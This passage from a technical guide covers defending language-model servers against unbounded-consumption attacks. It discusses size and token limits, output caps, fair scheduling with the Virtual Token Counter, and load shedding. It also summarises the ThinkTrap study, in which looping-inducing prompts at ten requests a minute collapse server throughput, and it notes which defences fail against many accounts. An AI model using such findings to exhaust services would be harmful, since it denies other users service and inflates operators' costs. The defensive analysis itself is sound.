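A loop monitor can act only after the model starts generating, and it misses requests that use a lot of compute without causing a loop. Operators therefore combine it with limits on request size, the number of requests per user, and each user's share of server capacity.

OWASP, a software security foundation, groups the attacks that these limits address under a single risk. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines this risk as an application letting users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences, which can lead to denial of service, financial loss or theft of the model through its outputs. The examples include floods of inputs, inputs longer than the model can read, unusually demanding queries and denial of wallet. The recommended defences include size checks, rate limits, timeouts and monitoring of resource use, but not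 an output cap or a loop detector. The category rose four places in the 2026 edition, which Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes to practitioners giving more weight to resource and cost exhaustion. It now ranks sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### Size and identity checks

A request first reaches a gateway, a program that receives requests for all the model servers and can refuse an oversized prompt before it uses any accelerator time. AIBrix's *Gateway Routing*, the guide to an open-source gateway, gives a default limit of 4 MiB per request, above which the client receives HTTP status 413. At four characters per token, 4 MiB of English text is about a million tokens, so this limit mainly protects the gateway. The operator also needs a limit counted in tokens, because at 128 KB of cache per token, a 100,000-token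 prompt to Llama 3.1 8B fills about 12 GB before the model writes anything.

Most of the other limits apply per user, so the gateway has to know who sent each request. AIBrix enforces its per-user limits only on requests that carry a `user` header, so a client can avoid these limits by leaving the header out. llm-d, an open-source project for serving models on many machines, warns that users who can state their own identity or priority will be able to abuse the system. The gateway should delete identity and priority headers from outside requests and set them itself. Red Hat's *Chapter 7. Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing* describes a gateway that does this automatically after authentication.

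### How ten requests a minute can fill a server

A common limit is a number of requests per minute. It controls how often a user sends something, but the load also depends on how long each request runs:

places occupied = requests per second × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

In the running example, the server has 16 batch places and generates 50 tokens a second in each. A user who sends 10 requests a minute and receives 400-token replies occupies 1.3 places on average. If all ten requests loop to the cap of 4,096 tokens, the same user occupies 13.7 places, or 85% of the server, without exceeding the request rate limit.

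In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 5 to 10 attack requests a minute cut a server's throughput to about 1% of its original level and made the wait for the first token up to 100 times longer. In the experiment they describe in most detail, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ran on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards with an output cap of 32,768 tokens. Each attack request kept the server busy for about four minutes, so at 10 a minute about 40 were running at once. By the 80th request, memory use on the busiest card had doubled from 4 to 8 GB, and requests began to fail or time out.

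Li and colleagues also tried lower output caps on this server. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, a cap of 256 still left the server significantly slower, and only a cap of 128 kept it stable. They conclude that a cap low enough to stop the attack would ruin the service.

That conclusion depends on the hardware. Ten 256-token requests a minute add up to only 43 tokens a second, and ten 128-token requests add up to 21. A server that struggles with 43 tokens a second has very little capacity, probably because the model ran on old consumer cards with a general-purpose library instead of a serving engine. In the running example, ten requests a minute with a cap of 1,024 tokens would occupy 3.4 of the 16 places, which would be a nuisance but would not cause an outage. The experiment is good evidence that a request limit is not enough, but it is weak evidence against output caps on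 faster servers.

The effect of the attack prompts also depended on the model. Prompts made for the 8-billion-parameter model often produced more than 4,096 tokens on models trained on the same DeepSeek data, but fewer than 800 on four other models of the Llama family. A fallback model with different training data is therefore the better choice for rerouting such requests.

### Limits on tokens and spending

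A token limit accounts for output length. Panaversity's course page *Envoy AI Gateway for LLM Traffic* shows how to limit each user to 100,000 tokens an hour. Not counting prompt tokens, that allows 250 healthy replies of 400 tokens or only 24 full loops. An attacker could still start all 24 loops at once and fill the server for more than a minute, so the operator also has to limit how many requests each user can run at the same time.

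The gateway on that page reads the token counts from the responses, so it presumably learns how many tokens a loop used only after the loop has ended, when it can refuse only later requests. An operator can avoid this delay by counting the full output cap against the token limit when a request arrives, then restoring the unused part when the request ends. However, a high cap can then restrict normal users. With a limit of 8,000 tokens a minute and a cap of 4,096, nobody can run two requests at once, even for short replies, unless the application asks for a lower cap.

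Spending limits work more slowly but restrict the total damage. At $1.50 per million output tokens, a user who sends 10 requests a minute all day costs about $9 if the replies are normal and $88 if every request loops. A daily limit of $15 per user would stop the looping requests after about four hours. The operator should set limits for individual users before one for the whole service, because an attacker who exhausts a shared budget shuts out everybody else. AWS recommends a softer option, which is to reduce the permitted request rate as spending approaches the daily budget.

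### Choosing the output cap

The output cap limits all long outputs, whether or not the text repeats. A lower cap also reduces the load a user can create within a request limit.

| Output cap | Longest loop | Places one user can fill with 10 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 20 s | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 40 s | 6.7 |
| 4,096 | 82 s | 13.7 |
| 32,768 | 655 s | 109 (the server has 16) |

The right cap on output length depends on how long answers are when the model isn't looping. A chat service whose traffic resembles the ShareGPT conversations could lower its cap from 4,096 to 2,000 tokens and cut off at most three answers in a thousand. The same cap would be too low for a reasoning model working on hard problems, so operators should set a separate cap for each model and type of task.

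To set the cap on output length, the operator can take the lengths of responses that ended on their own and choose a high percentile, such as the 99.5th. Responses that hit the old cap need a separate check, because some are loops and others are legitimate answers that needed more tokens. The gateway should enforce the cap, because if only the application sets `max_tokens`, an outsider who can call the server directly can request more. For reasoning models, a thinking budget can separately limit the reasoning trace.

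### The Virtual Token Counter

When several users compete for the server, a scheduler decides whose request starts next. Many engines simply take the oldest. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which keeps a running total of the service each user has received and favours the user with the lowest total. It works as follows:

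1. When a request arrives from a user who has nothing else waiting, the scheduler raises that user's counter to the lowest counter among the users with waiting requests. It never lowers a counter.
2. When the batch has room, the scheduler admits the oldest request of the user with the lowest counter, and adds the number of input tokens times a weight w_in to that counter.
3. After each generation step, the scheduler adds a weight w_out to a user's counter for every token that the user's requests have just produced.

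Output tokens normally have the higher weight because the model generates them one at a time. The counters rise during generation, so scheduling does not require predicting the length of an answer.

Without the first step, a user who sent nothing all night would return with a very low counter and could take every free place until that counter caught up with the others. If nobody is waiting when a request arrives, the scheduler uses the counter of the last user who left the queue for the comparison.

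Sheng and colleagues prove that for any two users, A and B, who both have requests waiting throughout a period, the difference in service has a fixed limit:

|W_A − W_B| ≤ 2 × max(w_in × L, w_out × M)

W is the weighted number of tokens a user receives in that period, L is the maximum input length, and M is the largest number of tokens that fit in the running batch. The limit does not depend on how long the period lasts or how many requests either user sends.

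### One user whose requests all loop

Suppose A and B share the server in the running example and both always have requests waiting. All of A's requests loop until they reach the cap, while each of B's replies is 400 tokens long. The prompts are short enough to ignore, and each output token adds 1 to a counter. A's requests have just filled all 16 places when B's first requests arrive.

| Time | Event | A's counter | B's counter |
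|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A's 16 loops start and B's requests wait | 0 | 0 |
| 82 s | The loops reach the cap and B gets all 16 places | 65,536 | 0 |
| 170 s | B has received 176 replies and A gets all 16 places | 65,536 | 70,400 |
| 252 s | A's next 16 loops reach the cap and B's turn begins | 131,072 | 70,400 |

In the long run, each user gets half the tokens, and B receives about 60 replies a minute. But B first waits 82 seconds for any of its requests to start, because VTC controls whose request starts next and does not interrupt running ones. In practice, requests would end at different times, which would make the switches between users less abrupt.

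The next table compares VTC with a scheduler that serves the oldest request first, assuming A's and B's requests arrive alternately. It also shows what happens when a loop monitor stops A's requests at token 600.

| Scheduler | A's requests end at token | A's share of output tokens | B's replies per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 4,096 | 91% | 11 |
| Oldest first | 600 | 60% | 48 |
| VTC | 4,096 | 50% | 60 |
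| VTC | 600 | 50% | 60 |
| VTC, with A limited to 10 requests a minute | 600 | 12.5% | 105 |

With VTC, B gets no more replies with the monitor than without it as long as A can keep sending new requests, because A uses the freed capacity to start more loops. The monitor still shortens B's longest wait from 82 to 12 seconds. If A also has a request limit, the freed capacity goes to B.

A limit on simultaneous requests is simpler. In this example, if no user may hold more than eight places, B can start at once in the eight that A can't use and receives 60 replies a minute, as many as with VTC. But those eight places stay empty when A is the only user. Sheng and colleagues point out the same trade-off in limiting each user's memory in the batch, which tightens the fairness bound but may leave capacity unused.

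### Fair scheduling in current systems

*Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a waiting time close to the one in the example. In its experiment, one client sent a steady, moderate load while another overloaded the server. With the paper's own scheduler, FairInference, the moderate client waited 3.2 seconds for its first token. It waited about 90 seconds (28 times as long) with VTC, and about 210 seconds (66 times as long) with the serving engine SGLang, which has no fairness mechanism. VTC more than halved the delay compared with SGLang, but few people would wait 90 seconds for a chatbot to start replying.

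FairInference estimates when each token would be ready if every client had its own fixed share of the hardware. It adds a permitted delay to each estimate to set a deadline, then schedules work to meet those deadlines. It can also reserve part of the cache so that a heavy client can't push out a moderate client's data. The results come from the designers' own test with two clients. The paper gives the permitted delay as 1 second in one place and 3 seconds in another.

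Others question whether tokens are the right unit. *Equinox* (2025) argues that measures of service in language models conflict, so its scheduler keeps one counter for fairness to users and another for resource use. Loops illustrate the problem. A full loop has about ten times as many tokens as a healthy reply, but it uses far more than ten times the cache memory. VTC can account for this, because Sheng and colleagues allow any cost function that rises with the number of tokens, including one that gives later tokens more weight.

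The production software AIBrix offers a simplified version of the algorithm, called `vtc-basic`. According to AIBrix, it scores each server by combining the user's recent token count with that server's load, then sends the request to the server with the lowest score. Sheng and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over, because the original algorithm decides whose request runs next, while `vtc-basic` decides which server runs a request.

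The llm-d project holds requests at the gateway when the servers are full. It then picks the highest priority level, a user within that level and a request from that user. Version 0.8 handled requests first come, first served by default, so operators had to turn on fairness between users themselves. Operators should also check what their chosen policy counts, because one that only alternates between users' requests would leave B with 11 replies a minute in the example.

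### Two defences against ThinkTrap

Li and colleagues tested two defences on a larger server with eight Huawei accelerators and a 70-billion-parameter model, again with 10 attack requests a minute. One was a repetition detector that ended a response when four-token strings recurred too often in a sliding window. The service still collapsed after several tens of attack requests, which Li and colleagues attribute to outputs that repeated ideas in varied wording. The detector also lowered throughput from the start, which is surprising for a rule that only counts strings and may reflect how they built it.

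The other defence was a scheduler that gives each request 1,024 tokens per turn and then moves it behind the waiting requests. Li and colleagues present it as a form of VTC, although the original VTC does not interrupt requests this way. The scheduler kept the service running against a single attacker but slowed long answers for normal users. However, *ThinkTrap* states in one passage that requests returned to the queue after 1,024 tokens and in another that the scheduler terminated them. If the scheduler terminated them, the experiment tested an output cap of 1,024 tokens, and the cap worked on this server although it had failed on the small one.

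Li and colleagues expect the scheduler to fail when several attackers send long requests at once, but they give no figures. Their expectation is plausible because VTC divides the server equally among accounts with waiting requests, so nine attacking accounts competing with one normal user would get 90% of it. A loop monitor does not have this weakness, because it checks each output regardless of which account requested it.

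### Refusing requests when the server is full

If demand still exceeds capacity, the gateway has to drop some requests (load shedding). Since version 0.9, llm-d has by default limited requests to 60 seconds in the queue and each priority level to 5,000 queued requests. It returns status 429 when the servers are overloaded and 503 when there is no server to send the request to, which helps clients determine when to retry later. Gateway API Inference Extension, a related project, rejects requests with a negative priority as soon as all servers are full.

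These defaults suit a large installation. The server in the running example completes at most two healthy replies a second, so 5,000 requests would take it over 40 minutes. A limit of about 120 requests fits a 60-second lifetime better. With that lifetime, B's first requests in the VTC example would expire before A's loops reached the cap. Load shedding keeps the server responsive, but it can refuse users who didn't cause the overload unless a fair scheduler or a loop monitor deals with the cause.

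### Agents that repeat tool calls

An agent can waste resources even when every response is short. It may call the same search tool repeatedly, each time with a normal 100-token request. A monitor that checks one response at a time won't detect this. *Token Budgets* collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 of agents overrunning their budgets, across 21 software frameworks. It warns that one retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before an operator notices. OWASP covers tool-using models in a separate list for agents.

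Resource use grows faster than the number of calls, because an agent usually sends its whole history with each new call. If each of 50 calls adds 400 tokens to the history, the model writes or receives 20,000 new tokens but also processes 490,000 old ones. Prefix caching can reduce the computation, but the model still has to attend to the longer history on each call.

The limit therefore has to cover the whole session. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes limits on the number of model calls and the dollars spent per session. Both work only if every call in a session carries the same identifier, so the gateway should refuse agent calls without one. AWS also recommends a separate limit on tool calls, because each one costs money and returns data that the model has to read.

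### Which control works against which attack

The ratings in the table are based on how each control works and the evidence above. "Stops" means little of the attack's effect remains, and "reduces" means the control limits the effect but an attacker can still cause noticeable load.

| Attack | Input limit | Request limit | Token or spending limit | Output cap | Fair scheduling | Loop monitor | Load shedding |
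|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loops | misses | reduces | reduces | reduces | reduces | stops | reduces |
| Off-task reasoning | misses | reduces | reduces | reduces | reduces | reduces, if it compares meaning | reduces |
| Long output without repetition | misses | reduces | reduces | reduces | reduces | misses | reduces |
| Very large inputs | stops | reduces | reduces | misses | reduces | misses | reduces |
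| Many accounts with modest requests | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | misses | reduces |
| Agents repeating tool calls | misses | reduces | stops, if set per session | misses | reduces | misses | reduces |

An attack that spreads modest requests across many accounts is the hardest case, because every request looks normal and every account stays within its limits. The operator can make accounts harder to obtain, for example by requiring a payment method, and set one combined limit for all accounts that share a payment method. During an overload, the gateway can give established accounts priority over new ones.

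Long output without repetition has no dedicated control either, except a length filter that moves long requests to a low-priority queue.

### Order of deployment for a small operator

A small operator with one server and a single type of traffic does not need an elaborate scheduler. Red Hat's documentation says that flow control adds unnecessary complexity in that situation. A sensible order is:

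1. Set an input limit in tokens and an output cap for each task. The measure is the share of healthy answers that the cap cuts off.
2. Require a login and limit each user to a few simultaneous requests. The measure is the largest number of batch places that one user holds at any time.
3. Switch on an exact-copy loop rule. The measures are the share of output tokens spent in loops and the false-alarm rate.
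4. Set a daily spending limit for each user. The measure is the largest daily bill that any one user has caused.
5. Limit the length of the queue. The measure is the longest wait for a first token among accepted requests.

If the application calls another company's model, the spending limit should come first, because the bill is then the main risk.

### Order of deployment for a large provider

A large provider can't rely on knowing its users, and its traffic is more varied. It needs input limits and output caps from the start too, but the rest of the order changes:

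1. Derive every user's identity from authentication. The measure is the share of requests that reach a server without a verified identity, which should be zero.
2. Charge token limits when a request arrives and refund what it doesn't use. The measure is how far any user exceeds the limit in a burst.
3. Schedule by tokens or a better estimate of cost, and limit each user's simultaneous requests. The measure is how much longer a moderate user waits for a first token when another user overloads the server.
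4. Run a cheap loop monitor on all responses and a monitor that compares meaning on reasoning traces. The measure is the share of responses at the output cap that turn out to be loops the monitor missed.
5. Set limits for whole agent sessions. The measure is the number of calls and the cost of the most expensive sessions.
6. Add load shedding by priority. The measure is the share of refused requests that came from users who were below their fair share.

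Both kinds of operator can test the whole arrangement on a spare server by replaying stored loops at 10 requests a minute from one account, then spreading the same loops over 20 accounts. If normal users wait much longer in the second test, the defence relies too heavily on per-account limits.
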